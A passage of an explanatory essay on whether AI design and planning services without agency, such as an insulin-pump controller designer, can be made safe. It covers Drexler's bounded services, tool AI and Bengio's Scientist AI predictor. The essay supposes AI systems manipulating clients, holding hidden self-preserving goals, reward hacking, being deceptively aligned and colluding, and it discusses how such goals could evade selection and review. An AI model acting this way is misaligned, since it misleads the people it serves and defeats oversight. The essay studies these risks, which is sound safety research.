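# Whether AI design and planning services without agency can be made safe

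## What a design service is and how it differs from an agent

An AI design service is an AI system that discusses what a client wants, searches for solutions and proposes designs or plans, but does not carry them out. People read the proposals and decide what to build. The idea is part of a long debate in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. Many of the worst outcomes the field describes involve systems that act on their own, in pursuit of aims that nobody meant them to have. A design service might still provide much of the value of advanced AI while leaving people to act on its proposals, but researchers disagree about whether that would make it safe.

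Drexler (2019) made the optimistic claim most directly in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He claimed that AI systems well beyond human ability can "safely converse with humans, perform creative search, and propose designs" for people to build and deploy. Creative search means generating many candidate designs, scoring them and keeping the best.

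Drexler treats design as a kind of planning. Planning relates means to ends, and an engineer does this by fitting finite materials, time and money to a purpose that is itself limited in space, time and value. A design service is therefore a planner, and nobody can defend it by claiming that it does less than plan. Drexler grants that, to be useful, such a system has to model the outside world, formulate plans and communicate with people, all of which classic accounts of dangerous AI list as hazards. His case for safety rests on dividing the work into bounded tasks.

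Suppose a medical-device company asks a design service for the dosing controller of an insulin pump. The controller is the software that reads a diabetic patient's blood sugar from a sensor and decides how much insulin to deliver. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which harms the patient, and too much can push it low enough to kill. The company and the service first discuss what the controller must and must not do. They write this down as a specification, which covers the blood sugar range to hold, the largest dose allowed in an hour, and what happens when the sensor fails. The service then generates thousands of candidate control programs and runs each one on simulated patients. The simulator is the evaluator, meaning whatever scores the candidates. An evaluator can also be a test, a learned model or a person. The service hands over the best-scoring program with an explanation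 of how it works and how well it should perform, and the company's engineers decide whether to build it.

### Agents, oracles and tools

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs or actions in order to bring about some state of the world. Decision theory has an idealised version, which picks the action $a^*$ with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $a$ ranges over the available actions and $s$ over the states the world might end up in. $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of $s$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is the value the agent places on $s$. Real systems only approximate this, but they still forecast what each action leads to and rank the results.

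An oracle is an AI system limited to answering questions. This limit restricts the system's outputs but leaves its internal workings largely unspecified. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an oracle as an agent whose designers allow it no action except answering. They expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers.

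In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky criticised a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI for ignoring the distinction between agents and what he called "tool AI". He described each as a pair of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Neither of the tool's instructions is to make P large in the world, so the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

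That is also why Karnofsky refused to call a tool an oracle. The oracles he had read about were agents, either with goals that people hoped to contain by force or with a wish to be helpful that their builders had somehow given them. A tool in his sense has nothing to contain, though it can still misread a question and rank the wrong option first. It also takes D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool recommends collecting it and explains why. Run this way, the pump service might recommend a study of how sensors drift with age, but it would not order one.

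The contrast is clear, but it depends on a condition that Karnofsky stated himself: programmers must be able to separate the calculating from the executing. In hand-written software they usually can. Today's leading systems are neural networks whose behaviour comes out of training, and a network can plan without any visible planning step, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, illustrate with a chess network that proposes a move at once. Programmers still control the scaffold, the ordinary readable code that calls the model and decides what happens to its output, so they can still choose "display" over "execute". What they can't do by editing the scaffold is guarantee that the network computed the best answer to the question and nothing else. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the Singularity Institute, went further and argued that a strong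 enough planner is dangerous whichever second step follows.)

A design service is closest to tool AI, but Karnofsky's tool receives P, the parameter to maximize, from its user, whereas a design service helps the user write it. The service and the client discuss the specification first, so a client who arrives with a vague wish for "a better pump" will leave with requirements that the service helped to word. This gives the service more influence than a route planner has.

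In late 2026, companies and researchers widely run the leading AI models as agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among other recent feats, AI translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and autonomously found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches. To get a pure design service, someone therefore has to choose to restrict the model.

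### The components of agency

The distinction between tool and agent is easier to work with if we treat agency as a matter of degree. LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, divides agency into three components. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains them for a general audience.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities does not, though it acquires a preference if its builders penalise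 errors on one class twice as heavily. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. A highly intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances can't affect anything, and a highly intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular end.

In the pump example, the disagreement seems to be mainly about goal-directedness. The service needs a lot of intelligence to be useful, and its affordances are narrow by definition, though not zero, since people read what it writes and may act on it. It has to rank designs, so it has preferences of a sort, such as favouring the controller that keeps simulated patients in range. A system that only predicts could do without such preferences. The question is whether training leaves the service with only the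 preferences among candidate controllers that the client asked for, or also with preferences about what happens in the company and the world. LawZero's researchers don't want to rely on the absence of a single component. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose restricting both affordances and goal-directedness, following the engineering principle that a safety measure should have a backup.

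### When text is an action

A serious objection is that restricting a system's output does not restrict its agency at all. The decision-theory formula stays the same if every $a$ is a piece of text. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) models an oracle this way, as an agent whose every possible action is to display an answer on a screen. The oracle's answers can also affect what it observes later. Someone reads Monday's answer, acts on it, and comes back on Tuesday with a question that Monday's answer helped to shape. From the outside, this is the same loop of acting and observing that a robot goes through, except that people carry out the physical actions.

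*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) examines how this affects a question-answering system that is rewarded for being right. Because people read the answer before the outcome is settled, the system can influence the outcome and has an incentive to do so, for instance with a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the company asks which of two controllers its engineers will end up preferring, the system can make either answer correct by arguing for it persuasively enough. This can happen without a malicious design. Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

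Even Google Maps affects the world more than Karnofsky's description suggests. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on why users will tend to prefer agents, points out that driving directions are meant to be followed, and that traffic changes when enough people follow them.

I̶t̶ follows that the output channel can't decide whether a system is an agent.

Whether a system is an agent depends on how it selects its output. The pump search, as described, picks the controller $d$ that scores highest on simulated patients, and that score doesn't depend on what anyone will do after reading about $d$. A system that forecast the engineers' reactions and chose the message most likely to get a particular controller built would be an agent, even if it, like the pump search, sent only text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make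 the same distinction for predictions. A system can forecast what agents will do, and even what its own answers will cause, without choosing its answers to bring about those effects. The objection therefore doesn't show that every oracle is an agent, though it does show that a text-only interface is no evidence that a system isn't one.

A user can also turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results. The 2025 paper from Bengio's group lists this among the ways someone might turn the group's proposed system into an agent, deliberately or by accident. A design service can become an agent in the same way if its client builds every proposal without reading it.

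### Instrumental subgoals

The usual reason for worrying about a pump designer with goals of its own, even harmless ones, is that some subgoals help with almost any goal. Drexler recalls an example Marvin Minsky gave around 1990, in which the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed five such instrumental subgoals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bengio and colleagues, in 2026, cite arguments that these subgoals are near-universal results of goal-directed optimisation. Drexler replies that they are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that a system translating one sentence gains nothing from pursuing them. Minsky's example suggests that limits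 on time and resources, rather than a narrow subject, remove the reason to pursue these subgoals, since chess is already a very narrow subject. Finding the best controller that a week of computing can produce is a bounded task in Drexler's sense, but finding the best possible controller may not be.

### Four meanings of "safe"

People who argue about whether a design service is safe may have any of four things in mind.

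One is that the service has no hidden goals, meaning aims that training produced without anyone specifying them. If training had left the pump service with a tendency to keep itself in use, it might favour controllers that need its constant updates over better ones that don't. Most of the literature on agents is about this danger, and Drexler mainly has it in mind when he argues that design work need not bring the classic risks of AI agents.

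Another is that the service does not manipulate the client. Manipulation could result from hidden goals or from commercial pressure. Drexler expects that competition for market share may favour systems with "perversely seductive" behaviour, much as it favours news that spreads regardless of truth. For example, a service tuned on customer ratings might learn to play down a controller's weak points because engineers give reassuring reports higher ratings.

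A design can also contain flaws that nobody detects, even when no bad motive is involved. For example, if the simulated patients never exercised after a meal, the winning controller might give a dangerous dose to real patients who do. Human review offers limited protection because, as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* observes, people check a tool's answers less the more they trust it. Drexler also warns that systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results, and that human oversight alone won't prevent "enormous problems".

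Last, a client might use a service to do harm, even if the service is honest, has no goals and is excellent at its job. For example, the client might ask it for a pump that delivers a fatal dose on a remote signal. The examples in the 2025 paper from Bengio's group are larger in scale and include bioweapons and propaganda tailored to swing elections.

An argument can establish safety in one of these senses without establishing it in the others. The 2026 safety proof by Bengio and colleagues concerns harm from goals that arise inside the predictor, and they expressly exclude honest mistakes and human misuse. Greater skill might make a service safer in one sense and more dangerous in another, since a service that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful to a poisoner.

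Still, the four are not equally independent. If a service is confined to proposals, a hidden goal can affect the world only through what the service tells the client and what it puts into the design. A company that could reliably resist persuasion and find the flaws in a controller would be protected against a good deal of hidden intent without having to detect it. How much a design service can be trusted depends heavily on whether people can do those two things against a system more capable than they are.

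## Drexler's argument that design work divides into bounded tasks

Drexler bases his case for a safe design service on how engineers already divide their work. Some people record what the client wants, and others write requirements, draft designs, simulate them and review the results. Each job has a limited purpose, a budget and a deadline. Drexler argues that if AI systems did these jobs separately, people could have superhuman designs without building anything that pursues goals in the world.

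Drexler's argument is part of a broader view of advanced AI that he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents and another might develop new services, so a large enough collection can take on any task even if no single service can. "Comprehensive" is his counterpart to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a single system that can do any intellectual task. He expects developers to build such a collection before AGI, by automating their own research piece by piece.

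Design is a difficult case for Drexler's view because a system that models the world, plans and talks to people fits Bostrom's warning about oracles that might recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler expects great demand for such systems anyway. He objects to the usual next step of handing the whole job to one AGI agent that responds to a request by optimising a utility function over states of the world. Such an agent can by definition do anything, including design a pump, so assuming one doesn't explain how the design work gets done.

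### The insulin pump in Drexler's architecture

In the architecture Drexler outlines, the pump company's engineers use a conversational interface. It accepts ordinary language, sketches, gestures and references to earlier products, and turns them into an informal description of what the engineers want, such as a controller that handles forgotten meals.

A second layer translates between this description and a formal specification. "Avoid dangerous lows" might become a requirement that simulated patients spend less than 4% of the time below 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. An appendix to Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) describes an earlier version of the architecture, in which this layer flags requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet so that the interface can raise them with the user. If the company wants blood sugar back in range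 soon after a large meal but caps the hourly dose too low to achieve it, this layer should flag the conflict before the search begins.

The core of the service, not the interface, then does the engineering. It runs the creative search, scoring candidates against the specification and against general constraints that a client would take for granted, such as that the pump shouldn't wake its user every hour. In the 2015 version, separate components generate and evaluate the designs, and the evaluators can call on outside simulation software.

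A curator component adds a design to a shared library only if it is novel and performs well, and stores it in a compact, general form. A dosing rule that handles sensor failure well in one client's pump could then be used in another's. The library lets the service build on experience without changing its models.

Finally, AI systems help screen the winning controller and compare it with competing designs, including by predicting what people would object to. If the company builds the pump, experience with real patients informs later designs. Other AI systems develop and upgrade the components of the design service.

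Drexler expects real systems to be divided more finely than this, because designing a circuit takes different methods from designing an airframe. He also thinks that a single opaque agent would have to do all the same jobs internally: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." But he treats the degree of integration as a matter of convenience, to be weighed against the benefits of separation, such as finding faults more easily. Developers therefore have to choose whether to keep the jobs in separate, visible components.

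### The argument from selection

Drexler also considers the pressures on each component during development, because a diagram of jobs doesn't establish what will develop inside the systems that do them.

1. Developers optimise each component for a bounded task and keep the versions that do it best. This applies to the components of the design service and also to the AI systems that build those components.
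2. Computing time, memory and training are expensive, so developers favour versions that use less of them.
3. Anything a component does outside its task uses resources and earns nothing, which puts that version at a disadvantage.
4. The harder developers optimise, the less off-task activity survives.
5. No component has the task of optimising its own structure or a utility function over states of the world. A dangerous agent would therefore have to grow out of off-task activity, which selection works against.

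The fourth step is that more optimisation can make an AI system less dangerous, contrary to a common intuition. Drexler compares AI components to vehicles. A car optimised for racing can't also carry a busload of passengers. He writes that components under similar pressure to do one job will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". His argument requires that the objective be limited in space, time and scope, and that the scoring penalise resource use and unintended effects. He considers these conditions natural for services.

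The argument is persuasive for the glucose simulator, because a version that used part of each run to model the company's purchasing department would simulate fewer patients per hour and lose to one that didn't.

The fifth step is more fragile, because Drexler's architecture uses experience from deployed products to upgrade the service. Developers could use data from real patients to correct the simulator, which would leave its task bounded. They could also tune the conversational interface on how often clients build what the service proposes. That would train a component to bring about an event in the world, even if nobody described it that way. For AI advisers, Drexler's remedy is to score advice by what would happen if the client took it, which removes the reward for getting the client to take it. Dividing the service into components doesn't determine which kind of feedback developers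 use.

### Hidden goals that cost almost nothing

The selection argument relies on off-task activity being expensive enough to matter. Drexler gives no formula for this, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose developers score each version of a component by

$$S = T - \lambda C$$

where $T$ is how well it does its task, $C$ is the resources it uses and $\lambda$ is the weight that developers put on cost. A hidden goal changes the score by

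$$\Delta S = \Delta T - \lambda\,\Delta C$$

Selection reliably removes the goal only if $\Delta S$ is negative and large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation between versions.

A goal that keeps a component busy making elaborate plans would fail this test, but a goal can also lie dormant. Suppose a component with the tendency to favour controllers that need the service's own updates spends one millisecond of an hour-long run looking for a chance to act on it, or about 0.00003% of the running time. If the scores of otherwise equal versions differ by even a tenth of a percent, that variation will hide the time saved by removing the tendency, and selecting for efficiency won't pick out the version without it. $\Delta T$ could also be positive. An aim such as pleasing the grader could raise the measured score, and selection would then favour it.

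Elsewhere in the 2019 report, Drexler makes a narrower claim that is consistent with this. He writes that components might perform unknown tasks, but that those tasks won't be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Components could therefore still perform irrelevant tasks that use few resources, or tasks that use many resources but improve the score.

His partial answer is that developers can deliberately set $\lambda$ above the market price of computing, to eliminate any capacity for modelling and planning that the task doesn't require. This could help a good deal in some components, because a goal about the outside world is useless without some knowledge of that world and some ability to plan in it. A glucose simulator would have to acquire both along with the goal, which would take much more computing. The conversational interface already needs a model of people and what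 they want, so adding a goal might take very little more. The selection argument therefore seems fairly strong for narrow components in the core of the service but weak for those that deal with people.

### Separating the ability to learn from knowledge

Drexler's 2015 proposal is more aggressive, since it is meant to deprive components of the knowledge a system would need to pursue a dangerous goal. He assumes that AI systems are on the verge of rapidly improving themselves, that nobody understands their internal workings, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway, and that no full solution to the problem of dangerous agents exists.

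His proposal is to have such a system build the smallest possible learner. MDL stands for minimum description length, a principle that favours the shortest adequate description of something. Developers would ask the capable but untrusted AI to rewrite a learning system so that it takes as few bits as possible to specify, while still being able to learn a broad range of test tasks when taught. In the 2019 report, Drexler calls the result a learning kernel. The aim is roughly

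$$\min_K \; L(K) + \mu R(K) \quad \text{such that } K \text{ can learn every test task well enough}$$

where $L(K)$ is the length of the kernel's description in bits and $R(K)$ is the resources it consumes as it develops into working systems. The weight $\mu$ is small, just large enough to exclude kernels that would need absurd amounts of computing.

Distilling a learner to its shortest form should leave very few facts about the world in it. Human infants can learn any language but start with no vocabulary, and Drexler points out that vocabulary is bulky, easy to teach later and impossible to guess. The same is true of much of biology and all of history. A specific plan directed at the outside world has to contain such facts, so he expects distillation to remove such plans as well.

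But the untrusted AI might hide a plan inside structures that the learner needs. Drexler replies that the distillation process can write new, compact structures that serve the same function, and that nobody has to understand the old ones to discard them. This helps only if the system doing the rewriting doesn't copy the plan into the new structures. He suggests distilling from a version of the AI saved before it became worrying, and in 2019 he also suggests having diverse systems compete to produce the most compact kernel.

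Developers would then teach copies of the learner only what each job requires, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. The controller generator might study control theory, pump hardware and the physiology of glucose, but not marketing, law or English. A second round of distillation could remove its ability to learn more. Each new task would start from the same saved state, so the generator would remember nothing about earlier clients, and only the library of designs would grow.

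If this worked, it would deal better than efficiency does with hidden goals that take few resources to pursue. A generator that has no information about companies or software updates can't pursue the goal of keeping its maker in business. But a component may be able to infer more than it is told, and Drexler admits that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much when the material it receives includes informal knowledge of the world. For example, a pump specification that covers forgotten meals and failing sensors reveals quite a lot about people and products.

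He also says that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves. Someone could assemble safe specialists into a system whose overall capabilities have no effective limits. Circuit design and strategic planning also both involve reasoning from ends to means, which is a continuum, so there is no obvious point where engineering stops and dangerous planning begins.

### One model in every role

The AI industry has since gone in nearly the opposite direction. Developers train one large language model on a very wide range of text, then adapt it to particular jobs with further training and written instructions. In a pump service built this way, a single model could interview the client, write the specification, propose controllers and explain the selected one, while ordinary software simulated the patients.

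In 2023, Drexler reviewed his 2019 report in light of language models. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and he acknowledged that a single general technology now provided many of them. He thought his account still applied, because developers can easily adapt a general model to a focused role and often get cheaper and more reliable results. He had also predicted the pressure to make models smaller and faster.

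Drexler conceded, though, that language models had significantly, if not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that one general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought. He also did not find it reassuring that a model without goals of its own can readily play the part of an agent that has them, and that the right prompt can get it to propose plans for world conquest.

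The selection argument is hard to apply to a general model, because capacities that are irrelevant to one role are necessary for another. Generating controllers doesn't require a detailed understanding of what persuades engineers, but interviewing them and explaining designs to them does. If the same model does both jobs, developers have no efficiency reason to remove that understanding. Knowledge metering doesn't help much either, since the model needs broad knowledge to be useful.

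By 2019, Drexler had partly moved away from restricting what AI systems know. He argued that a translation system could know a great deal about the world and still only translate, so developers need to limit its task but not its knowledge. This may well be right for most systems in practice. But without limits on knowledge, developers lose the protection that a system's ignorance would provide, so safety depends more on training not having produced a harmful goal.

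The architecture still gives some protection. The scaffold can start every call from the same frozen model with no memory of earlier calls, show the controller generator only the formal specification, and accept only a control program from it. A model pursuing a goal that required several steps would have to work through these narrow channels. Copies of one model might still manage it, because they would share whatever goal training had left in them, although Drexler thinks deceptive cooperation between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

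### Can separate components compete?

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), one of several replies written soon after the 2019 report appeared, argues that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, was sympathetic to the prediction that AI services would replace people in most cognitively demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything, but he doubted that collections of services would stay ahead after that.

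One reason was that many complex tasks don't split neatly. Ngo's example was writing his own reply, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. Though he didn't object to modules as such, he thought that modules with roles and connections that people can understand would lose to ones that a system had learned for itself. He also pointed out that if nobody has to understand the modules, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service.

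Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report in detail, similarly objected that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, a system that learns a whole task end to end will beat a structured collection of services at that task. He noted that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He granted that the structured system would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

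Drexler answered in an email exchange that Shah published in part. He argued that broad capability consists of many separate end-to-end tasks, and that skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few useful links between them. He added that whatever mechanism integrates skills inside an opaque agent should also be able to integrate services. Shah suspected that the sparse links reflected the limits of human minds more than the nature of the tasks. He also thought that as developers integrated services more closely, it would become harder to tell what any one service knew, and the safety benefits would fade. Two years later he described a pattern in which structured systems handle the most complex tasks of the day, and unified systems take over each task as data and computing power grow.

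Developments since then seem to support Shah about the components, since general models have displaced many specialised ones, but Drexler has a better case about how people combine them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler (2026) points to the dominance of compound systems, in which several components work together, and to "agentic" workflows that organise task-focused behaviour. These workflows assign separate roles, but the same kind of general model can fill many of them, so they provide less isolation than he originally had in mind.

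The objection about splitting tasks is also weaker for engineering than for essay writing, because human engineers do divide their work, though imperfectly. In the pump, a filter that smooths noisy sensor readings also delays them, so the dosing rule has to be more cautious, and some component has to balance smoothing against delay.

Ngo was particularly worried about the component that coordinates all the others. To combine modules for arbitrary new tasks, it would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning ability, and probably very long training episodes in which to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use the other modules to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would propose building the coordinator out of bounded services too, which leads back to the disagreement about whether a system divided this way can compete. A fixed program could probably coordinate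 a small task, such as a one-week search for a pump controller, but it is hard to see how one could coordinate a task as large as reducing deaths from diabetes worldwide.

Wei Dai, another researcher in the discussion, raised a problem that remains even if every component is bounded. Dai asked why giving a planning service an hour to produce a plan for curing cancer would stop it from returning one that involved deceiving people, or even human extinction. Shah conceded that he had been wrong to say that a bounded planner together with a bounded executor would have no instrumental subgoals. They would be subgoals of the plan instead of the service. He felt that this was a different and easier problem but couldn't fully explain why. One plausible reason is that people can read a plan and reject it. Still, a bounded task limits how long the service searches and what it gains from the outcome,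 but not what the design does once someone builds it.

### Remaining risks and the 2026 restatement

Drexler devotes a section of the 2019 report to what could still go wrong. AI services that can build any kind of AI system can also build dangerous agents, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services could strengthen people who intend harm. Even when nobody intends harm, they could disrupt businesses, employment, privacy and military security, and they could harm people while pleasing them, as addictive games do. Interacting services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler calls for further study of this behaviour, including with the agent-centred methods that he thinks the field relies on too heavily. He considers it especially difficult to deal with people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such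 as making as much money as possible.

Of these risks, only unintended agent-like behaviour counts against the claim that dividing up the work prevents dangerous agents from arising by accident. The others would remain even if the division worked perfectly. In 2023 Drexler said he expected the main threat to come from people acting irresponsibly, maliciously or in pursuit of power. Ngo's more mundane worry was that companies would remove people from decisions for efficiency and then give the combined system a goal like maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats, although Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves.

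The 2026 essay restates the whole position as the claim that intelligence is a resource that people can steer through structured workflows. (Drexler had Anthropic's model Claude identify and summarise the core of his earlier articles, then directed revisions and edited the result.) The workflows resemble those of large institutions. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with help from AI critics, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, and monitoring reveals problems that lead to revised plans. This goes further than a design service, because AI systems also carry out parts of the plans.

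Drexler links instrumental subgoals, such as self-preservation, to unbounded goals, but he denies that high capability requires unbounded goals. Evolution made self-preservation fundamental to animals because those without it left no descendants. Developers, however, select models for task performance, and the training objective doesn't include a model's survival.

This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will have the drives of animals, but it is weaker evidence about what training produces by accident. Drexler lists two such accidents among the real risks. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers intended. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding a different aim. He calls these engineering and governance problems and denies that they follow inevitably from capability. But pressure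 for efficiency might not remove a deceptively aligned model's hidden aim, since the model does its task well and may use few resources on that aim until it has an opportunity to pursue it.

The 2026 version therefore relies less on each component being free of bad aims. Drexler now expects trustworthy results to come from a structure in which rival systems propose, criticise and monitor, and no single component is critical. The pump company could then tolerate a controller generator with a hidden goal, as long as the critics and the company's own engineers could catch what it put into the design.

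## Bengio's argument for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Drexler's structure of competing proposers and critics needs at least one critic that the pump company can rely on. Yoshua Bengio's group at LawZero has proposed a way to build one, called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The company could ask it how likely a given controller is to cause a fatal overdose. Bengio compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict outcomes but have no preference among them.

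Bengio and colleagues set out the design as a research plan in February 2025 and followed it in July 2026 with a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous aims of its own. Drexler wanted to limit each component's task and, at one time, its knowledge. Bengio's group lets the Predictor learn anything, including how people deceive one another, but limits what its training rewards.

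### From text to probabilities

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict human writing, which means imitating people who have aims, and then learns to give answers people approve of. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the second stage as training models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. Bengio blames the deception and self-preservation that researchers have observed in models on both stages, and his design replaces them both.

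The first step is to rewrite the training text so that every statement in it is true. If a manufacturer's brochure claims that a glucose sensor is accurate to within 8%, the claim is attributed to the brochure, with the date and source. Only direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs are still stated as facts. If a thousand websites repeat the brochure, the Predictor learns about those websites, but not necessarily about the sensor.

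Most text would be in the "someone claimed x" form, which would give the network little practice with the factual form. The researchers therefore require it to estimate the probability of x itself whenever it explains why someone claimed x. The brochure might say the sensor is accurate because it is, or because someone wants to sell sensors. A user can later ask in the factual form whether the sensor is accurate, and should get an estimate of how likely that is rather than a prediction of what a salesperson would reply.

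The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from starting with a broad set of theories and reweighting them by how well they explain the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is the data set of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior, which weights the theories before any data. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior weight, so simpler theories get more weight. The posterior is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

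This averaging matters for safety. Suppose that glucose readings sometimes drop suddenly at night, and that two theories explain this equally well. Either patients are lying on the sensor, which makes it read low, or their blood sugar really is falling. A controller that ignores sudden drops is harmless under the first theory but injures, say, 2% of patients under the second. Ordinary training can produce a model that fits either theory alone, and so estimates the risk at 0% or 2%. The posterior gives both theories equal weight, so the estimate is 1%.

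No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so the Predictor, written $Q$, approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as that exercise speeds up the absorption of insulin. $Q$ estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that proposes statements need not be neutral as long as the one that judges them is, and they compare the pair to an untrusted prover and a reliable verifier in mathematics. That seems right for false statements, which $Q$ can score as improbable, but it is less clear for a one-sided selection of true ones.

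Bengio's group calls the Predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, as long as they depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and not on what will happen after it gives them.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event $H$, such as a patient's death from an overdose, and the guardrail compares the probability of $H$ if the system releases the answer with its probability if the system abstains:

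$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{abstain})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the context, and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds, which stretches out probabilities close to zero and one. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the answer.

If releasing a controller design raises the estimated chance of a death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then $\Delta$ is about 2.30. A rise from 10% to 50% gives about 2.20. A threshold between those two values would block the first design and release the second, even though the second adds far more risk. Log-odds work well for detecting small increases in the risk of a rare catastrophe, but a company using them for ordinary product safety would need a low threshold or a separate limit on absolute risk.

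In the formula, abstaining is also the safe fallback. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis. They admit that defining $H$ well enough to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because $H$ only affects the guardrail and the analysis, and the Predictor never learns to pursue or avoid it.

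### Training without feedback from consequences

A guardrail is of little use if the network behind it has an incentive to misreport risks. The main protection against this is consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a system's answers never feed back into what it learns. The data set stays fixed during a training run, and no part of the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of its answers.

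This excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) whenever the reward depends on the effects of the system's answers. Developers can't reward the Predictor for clients' approval or for getting a controller built. They also can't let it make forecasts in the real world and then train it on the errors, because it could reduce those errors by making the world more predictable. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude planning for better future performance, so Bengio, in his 2025 conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, rules out anticipated as well as actual interactions with the world.

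A system rewarded for how its controllers perform on simulated patients still learns to pursue an outcome, even though it never acts in the real world during training. The Predictor can't be trained this way either, because the posterior must be the only best solution to its training objective. The system can still learn from experience in a limited way, because if patients use the finished pump, developers can add the results to a larger data set as ordinary records and train a new Predictor on it.

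The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical version. Take possible futures that share the same past and that the prior treats as equally likely, and let $\sigma$ be a rule that swaps them around. Let $T(Q \to Q')$ be the probability that one training step turns a Predictor $Q$ into another Predictor $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant when

$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q')$$

for every such rule. In other words, if the futures trade places, training treats the relabelled Predictor exactly as it would have treated the original. A process that favoured Predictors whose answers helped one pump maker win a contract over an equally likely winner would fail the test, because swapping the two companies would change which Predictors it favoured.

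How much protection this gives depends on the symmetries available. In one of the paper's examples, a number drifts up or down at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence the drift. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer the number to zero, since swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The researchers call the condition strong and difficult to test from a system's behaviour, and they haven't worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

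A company could also break the plain-language rule without noticing. If it trained five Predictors and kept the one its customers liked best, it would have selected a Predictor for its effects on people, even without any reinforcement learning.

### The safety theorem

Even if training never rewards a dangerous Predictor, it might produce one by accident. The paper's main theorem (Theorem 5.26) limits the chance of this.

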